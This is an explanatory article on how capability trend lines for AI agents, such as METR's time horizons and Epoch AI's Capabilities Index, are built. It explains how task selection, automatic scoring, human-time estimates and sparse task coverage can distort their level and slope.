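# How task selection and reporting choices can distort capability trend lines for AI agents

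## How a trend line for AI agents is made

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it act on a computer by running commands, editing files, reading the results and trying again. Researchers make a capability trend line by plotting a measure of each model's ability as an agent against its release date, then drawing a line through the points to show the pace of progress. The best-known chart of this kind comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a research nonprofit. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) found that the length of the software tasks that leading models can complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

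Each point on METR's chart summarizes more than a thousand attempts at tasks, each of which passed or failed. To reduce these results to one number per model, the evaluators had to decide which tasks to set, how to rate their difficulty, what to count as a pass, which curve to fit and which models to include. Any of these decisions can make progress look faster, slower or smoother than it is.

### Why people wanted such a chart

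AI researchers have long compared models by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems. Kwa and colleagues objected that many benchmarks consist of artificial problems with no economic value, and that some benchmark makers keep only the problems that current models fail, which skews any comparison with people. They added that benchmarks saturate, meaning that the best models eventually pass almost everything and the scores no longer distinguish one model from another. As a result, no single benchmark could place GPT-2, a 2019 model that could barely stay on topic, on the same scale as the coding agents of 2025.

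To solve this problem, they measured tasks by how long a skilled person needs to complete them, an idea they credit to the AI researcher Richard Ngo. Readers who have never seen a benchmark can understand minutes and hours, and time is a continuous scale that covers everything from a one-second decision to a month-long project.

The chart drew attention far outside the field. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that the *New York Times* compared it to Moore's law, the long-running doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, and that the researcher Jacob Steinhardt likened it to the Keeling Curve, the record of rising carbon dioxide that guided climate policy. They think the chart helped prompt calls to slow AI development, including from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and US Senator Bernie Sanders, and they presume it persuaded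 investors too. AI companies use similar figures to describe where the technology is heading. According to the newsletter post *moving faster than policy*, Anthropic published a doubling time of four months alongside three scenarios for the future, the most extreme being AI that fully improves itself.

### From tasks to pass rates

METR assembles tasks, assigns each a human completion time, runs every agent on them several times, fits a success curve for each model, and plots the results against the models' release dates.

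METR originally tested the agents on a fixed suite of 170 tasks from three sources. HCAST supplied 97 software tasks that take people between one minute and 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven machine-learning research problems of eight hours each. METR wrote the remaining 66, called SWAA (Software Atomic Actions), which are fragments of work that take people one to 30 seconds. In one very short task, the agent has to pick which of four file names belongs to a shell script. In a 56-minute task, it has to write a program that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples. In one of the eight-hour tasks, it has to rewrite a trading simulator for a graphics processor, aiming to make it thirty times faster. A program scores every task without human judgment. METR has since enlarged the suite to 228 tasks.

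METR included the very short SWAA tasks to extend the trend line back to 2019. In an early trial, it used only HCAST and RE-Bench, on which models older than GPT-4 score close to zero, so the line could begin no earlier than 2023. The doubling time was about six months, but it fell to about three when the team left out the two models from 2023, which made any extrapolation fragile.

For the second step, METR paid people, called baseliners, to attempt the tasks while being timed. They were professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and they made more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If one person needs 30 minutes and another needs two hours, the geometric mean is one hour, because one hour is twice the first time and half the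 second. METR had no usable timings for 21 of the HCAST tasks, so its researchers estimated the human times for those tasks themselves.

Kwa and colleagues then tested 16 models released from 2019 to 2025, 12 of which were at the frontier when released, and ran each about eight times on each task. Every model worked inside a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and runs its loop of actions. GPT-2 could not take in enough text to use the scaffold, so the team entered a zero for it on every HCAST and RE-Bench task. They considered this fair because GPT-3, a much stronger model, scored zero on those tasks. For tasks with graded scores, the team converted each score to a pass or fail using a threshold that represented human performance. On RE-Bench, for example, the agent had to match the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours.

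### The success curve

Agents pass short tasks more often than long ones. To summarize the pattern for a given model, METR fits a success curve, which gives the chance of a pass as a function of human time:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

The symbols have the following meanings.

- p is the probability that the model passes a task.
- t is the human time of that task.
- h is the model's time horizon at a success rate of 50%.
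- β is the steepness of the curve, or how fast success falls off as tasks get longer.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

The human times, t, are known before the fit. The fit then finds the h and β that best match the model's passes and failures. When t equals h, the difference between the logarithms is zero and σ(0) is one half, so h is the human time for tasks that the model should have a 50% chance of completing.

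Suppose, as an invented example, that a model passes six of eight runs on a 15-minute task, four of eight on a one-hour task and two of eight on a four-hour task. The pass rates are 75%, 50% and 25%, so the 50% horizon, h, is one hour. With base-2 logarithms, each unit is a doubling of task length. The 15-minute task is two doublings shorter than h, so σ(2β) must equal 0.75. Since σ(x) is 0.75 when x is about 1.10, β is about 0.55. The curve can now predict pass rates for tasks that nobody ran. An eight-hour task is three doublings longer than h, so the model should pass it about 16% of the time. An 80% pass rate requires σ(x) = 0.8, which gives an x of about 1.39, so the 80% horizon is about 2.5 doublings shorter than h, or roughly ten minutes. This gap is typical, since Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

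The real fit differs in how it weights tasks. Many tasks come in families of near-variants, and a large family could dominate the result, so METR gives each task in a family of n tasks a weight of 1/√n.

The formula comes from item response theory, a set of statistical methods for educational and psychological tests. Statisticians using these methods usually estimate the difficulty of each question from test-takers' answers. METR instead uses the logarithm of the time humans take to complete each task, which allows the result to be expressed in minutes. This substitution assumes that difficulty for an AI rises in step with the logarithm of human time, an assumption Nguyen and Fithian dispute.

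METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it keeps its current estimates, explains that a two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take humans. Readers often think it means that the agent can work alone for two hours, but agents usually finish several times faster than humans on tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so the 50% success rate does not mean an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take humans between 90 minutes and three hours, it passed about a third every time, failed about a third every time, and had mixed results on the rest.

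Nguyen and Fithian also formally define what the curve estimates. They treat the suite as a sample from a large population of tasks. The horizon is the human time t at which the average pass rate, over all tasks of that length in the population, equals the chosen success rate. It therefore depends on both the model and the population of tasks, so the same model will have a different horizon if the population changes from, for instance, software to law.

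### From horizons to a forecast

Release dates are used only in the last step. METR plots each model's horizon h against its release date, with h on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal multiples, and fits a straight line by ordinary least squares. If log₂ h rises by c per month, the doubling time is 1/c months. The success curves don't assume exponential growth over time, so any such growth in the chart comes from the data.

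In 2025 the line had a doubling time of 207 days. To estimate the uncertainty, Kwa and colleagues resampled their task families, tasks and runs 10,000 times and refitted the line each time, which gave a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. The horizon grew from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, a factor of 3,300, or between eleven and twelve doublings in about six years. The doubling time at an 80% success rate was nearly the same, at 204 days.

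Kwa and colleagues extended the trend line to estimate when the 50% horizon would reach one month of work, or 167 hours. They chose a month partly because new employees start to be useful after about that long, and partly because Ngo had argued that an AI able to do a month's work in any field could write large applications, start companies and make scientific discoveries. Their central estimate was mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. Extending the faster pace of 2024 and 2025 would put about half the probability in 2027 or even late 2026, though that pace was estimated from only seven models. These intervals cover noise in the measurements, but not the chance that the trend changes or that results on the suite do not carry over to ordinary work. Those two possibilities account for most of the researchers' uncertainty.

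### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The other main trend line comes from Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI progress. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) merges many benchmarks into one score per model. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives a formula that closely resembles METR's:

expected score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, or ECI score. D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is its slope, or how sharply it separates models whose capability is close to its difficulty. Epoch AI estimates all three from the table of results alone. A benchmark counts as hard if models that do well elsewhere do badly on it, so the estimate doesn't require timing humans on the tasks. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. To raise its expected score from 20% to 80%, a model needs to gain about 35 ECI points on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, but only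 about 13 on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21.

This design lets the index include almost any benchmark scored from 0 to 1 and link old models to new ones through a chain of overlapping tests. The resulting scale, however, has no natural units and no maximum. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and those two choices set the scale for every other score. Because Epoch AI fits all models together, a model's score can change when new results come in for other models. Epoch AI's table of frontier scores lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 149.97, with an interval from 148.0 to 152.7, while its *Claude Opus 4.5* page gives 152.

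The vertical axis also means something different. Steady progress multiplies METR's time horizon by the same factor each year, so it forms a straight line only on a logarithmic scale. On the ECI, steady progress adds the same number of points each year, which forms a straight line on a linear scale. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has gained 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering), compared with 6 points a year for models of the older type. When Epoch AI launched the index, it noted that 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's time horizon. At that rate, 14 points a year equals a doubling every 4.3 months, and 6 points a year equals a doubling every ten months. The conversion is loose and may no longer hold.

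The essay *General capability* argues that the intervals of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) come from modelling assumptions, much as with IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 need not be the same increase in intelligence as the step from 115 to 130. Epoch AI partly agrees. It says equal gains should in theory be equally impressive, but it calls the absolute slope of the line meaningless and interprets only changes in slope, as signs that progress has sped up or slowed down. The index still matters for safety policy, since Anthropic used a version of it to evaluate its model Claude Mythos Preview under its own safety policy, according to the reference page *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

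### Level error and slope error

Suppose that some choice in the method distorts the measured horizons. Its effect on the trend depends on whether the distortion stays the same over the years. Write d for the release date, and take logarithms to base 2:

log h_measured(d) = log h_true(d) + b(d)

The true horizon is what a perfect measurement would give, and b(d) is the bias for models released at date d. A bias of 1 makes horizons look twice as long as they are, and a bias of −1 makes them look half as long.

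If b is the same at every date, all horizons are off by the same factor. The line moves up or down and keeps its slope. This is a level error, and it leaves the doubling time untouched. If b changes with the date, the line tilts, and the result is a slope error. Let the true horizon double every T months, so that its logarithm rises by 1/T each month, and let the bias rise by r each month. The measured logarithm then rises by 1/T + r, and the measured doubling time is

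T_measured = 1/(1/T + r)

Suppose the true doubling time is seven months and a bias grows over two years until it inflates measured horizons by a factor of 2. The bias adds one doubling in 24 months, or 1/24 of a doubling per month, so the measured doubling time is 1/(1/7 + 1/24), or 5.4 months. A bias that shrinks horizons by a factor of 2 over the same period gives 9.9 months. The time a bias takes to develop matters as much as its size. If the inflation takes six years to reach a factor of 2, the measured doubling time is 6.4 months, close to the true seven.

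An error in the doubling time can shift a forecast much more than an error in the measured horizons. Kwa and colleagues calculated both effects for o1, an OpenAI model with a horizon of 39 minutes, assuming that horizons double every 218 days. At that rate, a horizon of one month of work is eight doublings, or 4.8 years, away. The date would be 0.6 years later if all horizons were really half as long as measured, and 4.8 years later if the doubling time were really twice as long.

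A bias that varies from one model to the next, but does not drift over time, scatters the points around the trend line. With only a dozen models, this scatter can also tilt the line by chance.

Kwa and colleagues have good reason to be more confident in their slope than in the horizon of any single model. All the models face the same tasks, so if those tasks are easy for their length, every horizon comes out too long and the slope mostly stays the same. But this argument requires the error to affect weak and strong models alike, and the horizons of different generations depend on different tasks. GPT-2 passed 40% of the SWAA tasks, while every model from GPT-4 onward that METR ran on them passed at least 97%. Those tasks help determine the horizons of the oldest models but provide little information about recent ones. A mistake confined to the short tasks can therefore distort the early part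 of the line without affecting the rest, so a fixed error in the suite can cause an error in the horizons that varies with release date.

This happened when Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from open-source software projects. Annotators estimated how long each problem would take an engineer with a few hours' familiarity with the code. The resulting horizons were as follows.

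| Model | Horizon on METR's tasks (minutes) | Horizon on SWE-bench Verified (minutes) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 6.4 | 0.8 | 7.8 |
| GPT-4 1106 | 8.6 | 1.2 | 7.2 |
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 1.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (old) | 18.2 | 5.9 | 3.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | 29.0 | 16.9 | 1.7 |
| o1 | 39.2 | 51.2 | 0.8 |

Between GPT-4 1106 and o1, the horizon grew by a factor of 4.6 on METR's tasks and 43 on SWE-bench Verified. The doubling time on SWE-bench Verified was around 70 days, compared with 143 days for the 2024 models on METR's tasks. By the formula above, a bias that doubles about every 137 days would account for the whole difference.

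Kwa and colleagues suspect that the annotators' time estimates are inaccurate. They had baseliners attempt four of the tasks marked as fixes of under 15 minutes. The method assumed 3.9 minutes for these tasks, but the attempts took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Four tasks are limited evidence, and GPT-4o does not fit a steady decline in the ratio, but the size of the annotators' error roughly matches the models' ratios. The geometric mean of the four timings is 32.9 minutes, 8.4 times the assumed figure, and the two weakest models have ratios of 7 to 8. On tasks marked as one to four hours, estimates and timings differed by only about 10%, and o1, the strongest model in the comparison, has a ratio close to 1.

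## Selecting tasks that a computer can score

Evaluators choose tasks before they time anyone or fit a curve. METR needs more than a thousand attempts for each model on its chart. Having experts judge them all would be slow and expensive, so a program scores each one. A program can only score work if someone has defined the correct result in advance, which rules out much of what people do in their jobs.

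Selecting tasks that a computer can score very probably raises the level of the trend line. It may also make the slope steeper, but there is less evidence for this, and some evidence suggests the opposite.

### What a scoreable task leaves out

Each HCAST task consists of written instructions, from a sentence or two to a few paragraphs long, starting materials such as code or data, and a function that scores the result from 0 to 1. Kwa and colleagues designed the tasks to isolate a unit of work that someone can finish within a time limit, and they acknowledge that such tasks need much less context than a typical task in the middle of a larger project. By context they mean what experienced employees know and most outside experts do not. For instance, the maintainer of a software package may guess the cause of a bug from earlier bugs, and use the organization's priorities to choose between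 a quick patch and a thorough repair. That knowledge is hard to fit into a few paragraphs, so evaluators tend to choose tasks that don't require it. For this reason METR compares its agents with a new hire or a remote contractor rather than with an established employee.

Kwa and colleagues also included few tasks that require vision, because current models handle text better than images. An agent can solve every HCAST task by typing commands and editing files. METR's choices are typical of AI benchmarks. The newsletter Understanding AI describes the tasks in most of them as well defined, self-contained and easily verified.

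Automatic scoring also favors agents because AI companies train models in much the same way. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the attempts, and training makes the model more likely to repeat whatever passed. Any task with a scoring program can serve as a training problem. METR keeps most of its tasks private so that models do not train on them, but practice on thousands of similar problems can build the same skills. According to a January 2026 METR note on the limits of the method, written by one of the original paper's main authors, evaluators would have to build more realistic training environments than the AI companies do to get gradable tasks that did not overstate real-world performance at all, which is hard.

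### A higher line or a steeper one

If models have longer time horizons on checkable tasks than on a wider range of work, a trend line based on checkable tasks will overstate their horizons on the wider range. The trend line's growth rate will still be correct if the ratio between the two horizons is constant, but it will be too high if the ratio grows from older models to newer ones.

Training is one reason to expect the performance gap between checkable tasks and other work to grow. Reasoning models, which appeared in September 2024, owe much of their skill to reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. If that training helps less with other work, the gap will have widened since then. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI found faster progress on three metrics, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress may not have sped up as much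 on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

Task length could have a similar effect. According to the January note, every task in METR's suite is self-contained, while most months-long work involves collaboration. Many one-minute steps in a working day need no one else's help, so requiring tasks to be self-contained excludes little short work but most long work. Because long tasks determine the horizons of recent models, the overstatement could increase with each generation even if training had no such effect.

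### Choosing tasks within reach of the next models

According to the January note, METR mostly builds tasks that models cannot yet do but may be able to do in one or two years. This is sensible, since a task that no model will pass for a decade provides no information in the meantime. However, it means the builders' expectations about AI partly determine which long tasks enter the suite. METR tries to make its tasks equally fair to people and models, according to the note, but accepts that some selection bias may remain.

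This could steepen a trend line. Suppose the true horizon grows from one hour to four hours in 14 months, which is two doublings at seven months each. Suppose also that the one-hour tasks are a fair sample of one-hour work, but that for longer tasks the builders looked for work the next models might manage, and ended up with tasks as easy for an AI as typical tasks half as long. The later model will then pass half of the eight-hour tasks, so its measured horizon is eight hours instead of four. That is three doublings in 14 months, so the measured doubling time is 4.7 months.

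The tilt arises because evaluators use the same suite for several generations of models. If they replaced their long tasks every year and always chose work that was one or two years out of reach, each new model would face tasks with about the same bias. The error would then mainly affect the level of the trend line rather than its slope.

Some benchmark makers select by difficulty more aggressively. For HellaSwag and Humanity's Last Exam, they filtered the questions to favor those that the best models of the time got wrong. Those models start with very low scores partly because of the filter. Later models weren't used in the filtering, so they can score somewhat higher without being much better, and the trend line climbs too steeply at first. METR avoided this kind of filtering. Its staff wrote all the SWAA tasks before seeing any AI attempt them, and HCAST's designers aimed for realistic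 tasks rather than the hardest possible ones.

### Messier tasks

Kwa and colleagues tested whether agents do worse on work that looks less like a benchmark. They listed 16 features that they thought made real work harder for agents, such as a novel situation, a resource that can run out, or real-time coordination. They gave each HCAST and RE-Bench task one point for every feature it had. The tasks averaged 3.2 points out of 16, and none scored above 8. They estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

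Agents did worse on the messier HCAST tasks than task length alone would predict. Each extra point of messiness lowered the average success rate by about 8.1%, and messiness explained about a quarter of the variation (R² = 0.251). This is direct evidence of a level error, since a suite of clean tasks gives longer horizons than a suite of messy ones.

When the researchers split the tasks into a messier and a cleaner half, however, success on tasks of under an hour rose by 40 percentage points in both halves between January 2023 and May 2025. They found no sign that progress on the messier half had plateaued or was much slower.

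This result is reassuring only for the range of tasks it covers. No task in the suite has more than half the listed features, and every task has a scoring program, so the comparison is only between cleaner and messier tasks that a program can score. The 8.1% figure also can't be extrapolated far beyond that range. Extending a straight line to a task with a score of 12 would predict success about 70% lower than on the average task, and Kwa and colleagues offer the line only as a rough guide to the size of the effect.

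### Other domains

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the analysis beyond METR's own suite, using public scores on nine existing benchmarks for which METR could estimate human times. Except for self-driving, which needed a separate method, METR fitted success curves like those in the original paper, adding an allowance for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions. Many public leaderboards give only one overall score per model, which is not enough to estimate both the horizon h and the steepness β. In those cases METR assumed a β of 0.6, roughly the average on its own tasks, and solved for the h that would produce the observed score.

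| Domain | Examples | Horizon in the first half of 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions, contest mathematics and programming | GPQA, Mock AIME, LiveCodeBench | 50 to over 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer through its screen or a web browser | OSWorld, WebArena | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Self-driving | Tesla's Full Self-Driving | Measured differently | About 20 months |
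| Questions about videos | Video-MME, CG-Bench | No meaningful estimate | No meaningful estimate |

Computer use is the clearest case of a domain where agents' time horizons are shorter than in software but grow at a similar rate. A horizon 50 times shorter is 5.6 doublings behind. If horizons double about every four months, that is a delay of about two years, which is what METR found. On this evidence, a forecast of computer use based on the software trend would get the pace about right but the dates two years too early. Poor mouse control may explain part of the gap, since OSWorld's creators traced 75% of failures to inaccurate clicks, but METR doubts that it explains the poor results on WebArena.

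The agreement in slope is weaker than it looks, though, because OSWorld's trend depends on the assumed β. METR tested this shortcut on four benchmarks for which it had more detailed data. On its own suite, the shortcut gave horizons that were usually within 25% of the original ones. On the other three, AIME, GPQA and LiveCodeBench, it produced a steeper trend than the detailed data did. On LiveCodeBench, β is well above 0.6, so the shortcut overestimated the horizons of high-scoring models. For the AIME mathematics contest, METR attributed the difference to missing results for models from early 2024. The real slope for computer use could therefore be flatter than the estimate.

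Self-driving improved most slowly of the domains compared, and it is the only one whose data came from outside a benchmark. Because this is a single case measured in a different way, it does not establish that benchmarks favor skills that improve quickly. But METR thinks it plausible that people build benchmarks for domains where they expect progress soon, in which case a survey of benchmarks would mostly cover domains with fast progress. METR also says it does not know how far benchmarks differ from real tasks, or whether they differ by a constant factor or in their rate of improvement. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, rely on skills that these benchmarks mostly do not test.

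The time horizon does not work in some domains. METR excluded a benchmark if β was below 0.25 for more than half of the models, meaning that a doubling in length multiplied the odds of failure by less than 1.28. Video questions fell below this cutoff. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos of under two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. At that rate, its success would not drop to 50% until the videos were more than 1,000 minutes long. METR suspects that longer videos do not require more steps of reasoning, because questions about them are often no more complicated than questions about short ones. Irrelevant footage does not seem to be the reason. METR ran GPT-4o mini on the 3,000 questions of CG-Bench, whose makers marked the segments needed for each answer. Each doubling of the relevant footage lowered success by 0.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval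 that included zero.

A more puzzling exception is SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, each with a price. A job's price should roughly indicate how many hours it takes, yet the success rate of OpenAI's o1 did not correlate significantly with price. METR found this surprising because the jobs seem similar to the tasks in HCAST and SWE-bench Verified, and the January note's author still could not explain it. Prices may be a poor guide to working time. If they are a good guide, the link between task length and difficulty, which the whole method requires, holds for some sets of software tasks but not others.

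### An unusual machine-learning benchmark

WeirdML is a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, such as recognizing a shape from scattered points, many of which are noise. A program scores the answers, as with METR's tasks, but AI companies have probably done less to train for this kind of test. Models work without external tools, and Epoch AI says recent reinforcement learning has not focused on that setup. WeirdML can therefore help separate the effect of automatic scoring from the effect of training.

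*WeirdML Time Horizons* (2026), by the benchmark's creator, estimates time horizons for ten successive record-setting models. The horizons rose from 24 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, to 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The doubling time was 4.8 months (95% interval 3.8 to 5.8), which is between METR's estimates of about seven months over the long run and about four months since 2024.

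However, no one timed any humans. Four language models estimated how long a typical AI researcher would need to reach each of five score levels on the 17 tasks, and their estimates sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten. Before looking at the models' answers, the creator made estimates for three of the tasks. The creator's estimates were a third as long as the models' at the lowest score level and an eighth as long at the highest.

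Adjusting all the human times to match the creator's estimates cuts the horizons by a factor of three to eight, but lengthens the doubling time only from 4.8 to 5.7 months. The doubling time changes because the correction is larger for high scores, which matter more for strong models. Over the 32 months from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, the shorter doubling time gives about one extra doubling. Very poor estimates of human time can therefore leave the slope roughly unchanged, if they are about equally poor for easy and hard work.

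The results also show a problem with comparing tasks by length. When the creator fitted separate curves for GPT-5 at different score levels, horizons were shorter at the high levels than at the low ones. The suggested explanation is that some tasks take people a long time because they require a lot of routine code, where AI has a large advantage, while others take just as long because they require an insight. A suite's mix of the two would then affect its horizons even if every human completion time were exact.

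Epoch AI detected no acceleration on the second version of WeirdML, as one would expect if reinforcement learning had steepened the trend lines for the work it targets. But WeirdML has only about a year of data from before the reasoning models, which is too little to rule out a similar acceleration there.

### Text tasks from ordinary jobs

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used people instead of a program to score answers. They started from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalog of what workers do in each occupation. They used GPT-4 to select tasks for which a language model could cut the time needed by at least 10%, and wrote 12,078 examples covering 6,648 tasks. Five of 41 models attempted each example, and people with experience of the job rated the answers from 1 to 9. A rating of 7 or more meant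 that a manager would accept the work without edits.

The models reached that standard 60% of the time, and length made little difference. For every tenfold increase in human time, the log-odds of success (the natural logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures) fell by 0.27. In about half of the job families, such as management or legal work, length had no statistically significant relationship with success. The researchers call this pattern a rising tide, in which AI improves at short and long tasks together. METR's steeper curves resemble the alternative, a crashing wave, in which AI quickly goes from failing at nearly all tasks of a given length to succeeding at nearly all of them.

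The study's horizon lengths are evidence against the idea that ordinary work must give shorter horizons. The fitted curve for all 41 models together does not fall to 50% until human time reaches roughly 100 hours, while METR's estimate for o3 was 110 minutes. However, the two figures measure different things. The study used raters instead of a scoring program, but its task selection still favored self-contained text, because GPT-4 had already removed the jobs least suited to a language model and the remaining tasks fit into a written prompt. A rater who reads a document may also miss errors that would show up only when someone used it.

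On the slope, Mertens and colleagues report a doubling time of 2.7 months, faster than METR's. They also report that the failure rate halves only every 2.2 to 2.8 years, which sounds far slower. Both figures describe the same improvement, and the flat curve accounts for the contrast. If g is the monthly gain in log-odds at a fixed task length and β is the loss in log-odds when length doubles, then

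doubling time = β / g

Success on tasks of an hour and a half rose from about 60% to 70% between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025. This is a gain of 0.44 in log-odds over 15 months, so g, the monthly gain, is about 0.029. Log-odds fall by 0.27 for each tenfold increase in task length, so β, the fall per doubling, is about 0.08. Dividing β by g gives a doubling time of about 2.8 months, close to the published figure. With the β of 0.6 typical of METR's tasks, the same rise in success would give a doubling time of 20 months.

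A short doubling time can thus come from a flat success curve rather than from fast progress. A β of 0.08 is also well below the cutoff of 0.25 that METR used when it excluded video questions. The study is good evidence that models improved by 8 to 10 percentage points a year across a wide range of work that people judged, but it provides little support for any particular doubling time.

### Tests of judgment

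In November 2026 METR published results on work that is even harder to check. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented evaluations relevant to automating AI research, and its full title describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". The update covered much longer tasks for the time-horizon suite and tasks that call for judgment. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) summarized *MIT Technology Review*'s report on two of the judgment tasks.

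In one test, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Both results support the claim about level, since the same generation of models was completing very long software tasks.

METR also found improvement, rating newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. This is consistent with the staff's verdict only if a design can meet METR's bar without being useful to the staff. The ratings also have no unit, so they cannot be used to calculate a doubling time to compare with the one for software. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

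The writer Benjamin Todd is more confident. In *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress* (2026), he argues that people who expect AI to stall outside mathematics and coding mistake weaker performance for slower improvement. One of his main examples is LMCA, a benchmark from the nonprofit Redwood Research with more than a thousand arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety. Experts and models score each argument, and the benchmark compares their scores. Todd finds steady improvement over three years and projects that models will match the experts in the first half of 2028. He also cites a benchmark of legal work on which GPT-5.4 completed no tasks in March 2026 and GPT-6.2 completed about 16% in November.

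These examples are evidence against the view that progress is confined to checkable work, but they are less useful for comparing rates of progress. A rise from zero to 16% does not show how far below the threshold the earlier model was, and a score for agreement with experts cannot be converted into hours of human work. Some of the evidence is also easier to check than the label "unverifiable" suggests. Todd's benchmark for research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments, measures how little computing power a model needs to reach a given result, which a program can count. Todd acknowledges that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average, though probably still fast.

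## Gaps, revisions and public tasks in the task suite

Between January and November 2026, METR's suite had 228 tasks, ranging from about one second to 30 hours, so it had only a few tasks in any one part of that range. A model's horizon depends heavily on the tasks close to it in length, because those are the ones the model sometimes passes and sometimes fails. Where such tasks are scarce, a few results can move the horizon far up or down, which makes the trend line less smooth. Revising the suite can also change the slope, and METR's January 2026 revision steepened the line for models released since 2023. Public tasks could steepen it too, since newer models have had more opportunity to train on them, but METR's checks provide only weak evidence that this has happened.

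### Fourteen tasks between one and four hours

In December 2025 METR published a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% interval from under two hours to more than 20. The same day a researcher posting as shash42 objected, in *How to game the METR plot* (2025), that people were basing investments, research priorities and forecasts on very little data. According to the chart, the best models of 2025 had horizons between one and four hours, but only 14 tasks in the suite took humans between one and four hours to complete.

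Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results show how much a few tasks can affect a measured time horizon. It was the best model in METR's original results, with a horizon of 59 minutes. It passed about 60% (±15 points) of its attempts at tasks of one to two hours, which alone would suggest a horizon well over an hour, but it passed none of the six tasks of two to four hours. Most of those six were cybersecurity contests in which the player breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text.

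METR's success curve cannot stay near 60% and then drop suddenly to zero, so the best fit declines gradually and falls below the model's actual pass rates on tasks of 30 minutes to two hours. As a result, six failures lowered the horizon to 59 minutes.

The failures may have been due more to the tasks' subject than to their length. AI companies were cautious about hacking skills in early 2025, and shash42 suspects that Anthropic had avoided training the model on them. Nobody has confirmed this, but if it is true, the model's horizon partly reflected Anthropic's safety policy.

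### How far one task can move a horizon

A rough calculation shows how sensitive the horizon is. Suppose a suite has n tasks for every doubling of length, evenly spread, and the steepness β of the success curve is fixed. If a model's horizon doubles, its success rate on each task becomes what it used to be on tasks half as long. When these gains are added up over the whole suite, all but the two ends cancel out. If the model nearly always passes the shortest tasks, this leaves

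extra passes per doubling ≈ n(1 − p)

where p is its success rate on the longest tasks in the suite. Each extra task passed therefore lengthens the horizon by about 1/(n(1 − p)) doublings.

The range from one to four hours spans two doublings, so 14 tasks make n equal to 7. For a model that fails nearly all of the longest tasks, p is close to zero, and one extra pass would add a seventh of a doubling, or about 10%, to the time horizon. Two extra passes would add 22%. METR's actual fit also adjusts β, so a surprising result on a long task can have a larger effect.

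Actual scores agree fairly well with this estimate. One reader of shash42's post noted that Opus 4.5 scored about 75% on the whole suite and GPT-5 about 70%. That difference is eight or nine of the 170 tasks, and it was enough to give Opus 4.5 a horizon of 289 minutes and GPT-5 one of 138.

Luck on a few tasks scatters the points on both sides of the trend line, but deliberate practice pushes them upward. The paper that introduced HCAST describes the subject of every task, and most of those in the 1.5-to-3.5-hour range are cybersecurity contests or machine-learning engineering. A company could buy or generate training problems on the same subjects and pass several more tasks in that range, where each pass raises the measured horizon a lot. Shash42 does not accuse any company of doing this to raise its horizon. Companies have other reasons to train on these subjects, and OpenAI had said it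 was targeting them in its Codex coding models. Whatever the motive, such training would make horizons grow faster than ability in other kinds of software work.

### Replies to the critique

Shash42 also argued that the exponential trend was almost built into the method. Using only each model's overall score and an assumed β of 0.7, Shash42 reproduced a straight line on the logarithmic scale. This seemed to mean that any model that solved one more task would continue the trend.

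A METR employee, speaking personally, replied that other curves also produce the trend, so it does not come from the choice of curve. The employee attributed the trend to tasks being spread roughly evenly over the logarithm of their length and models' raw scores rising at a roughly steady rate. Another reader estimated success rates separately at each length, without assuming an overall curve, and found a similar trend with somewhat wider intervals.

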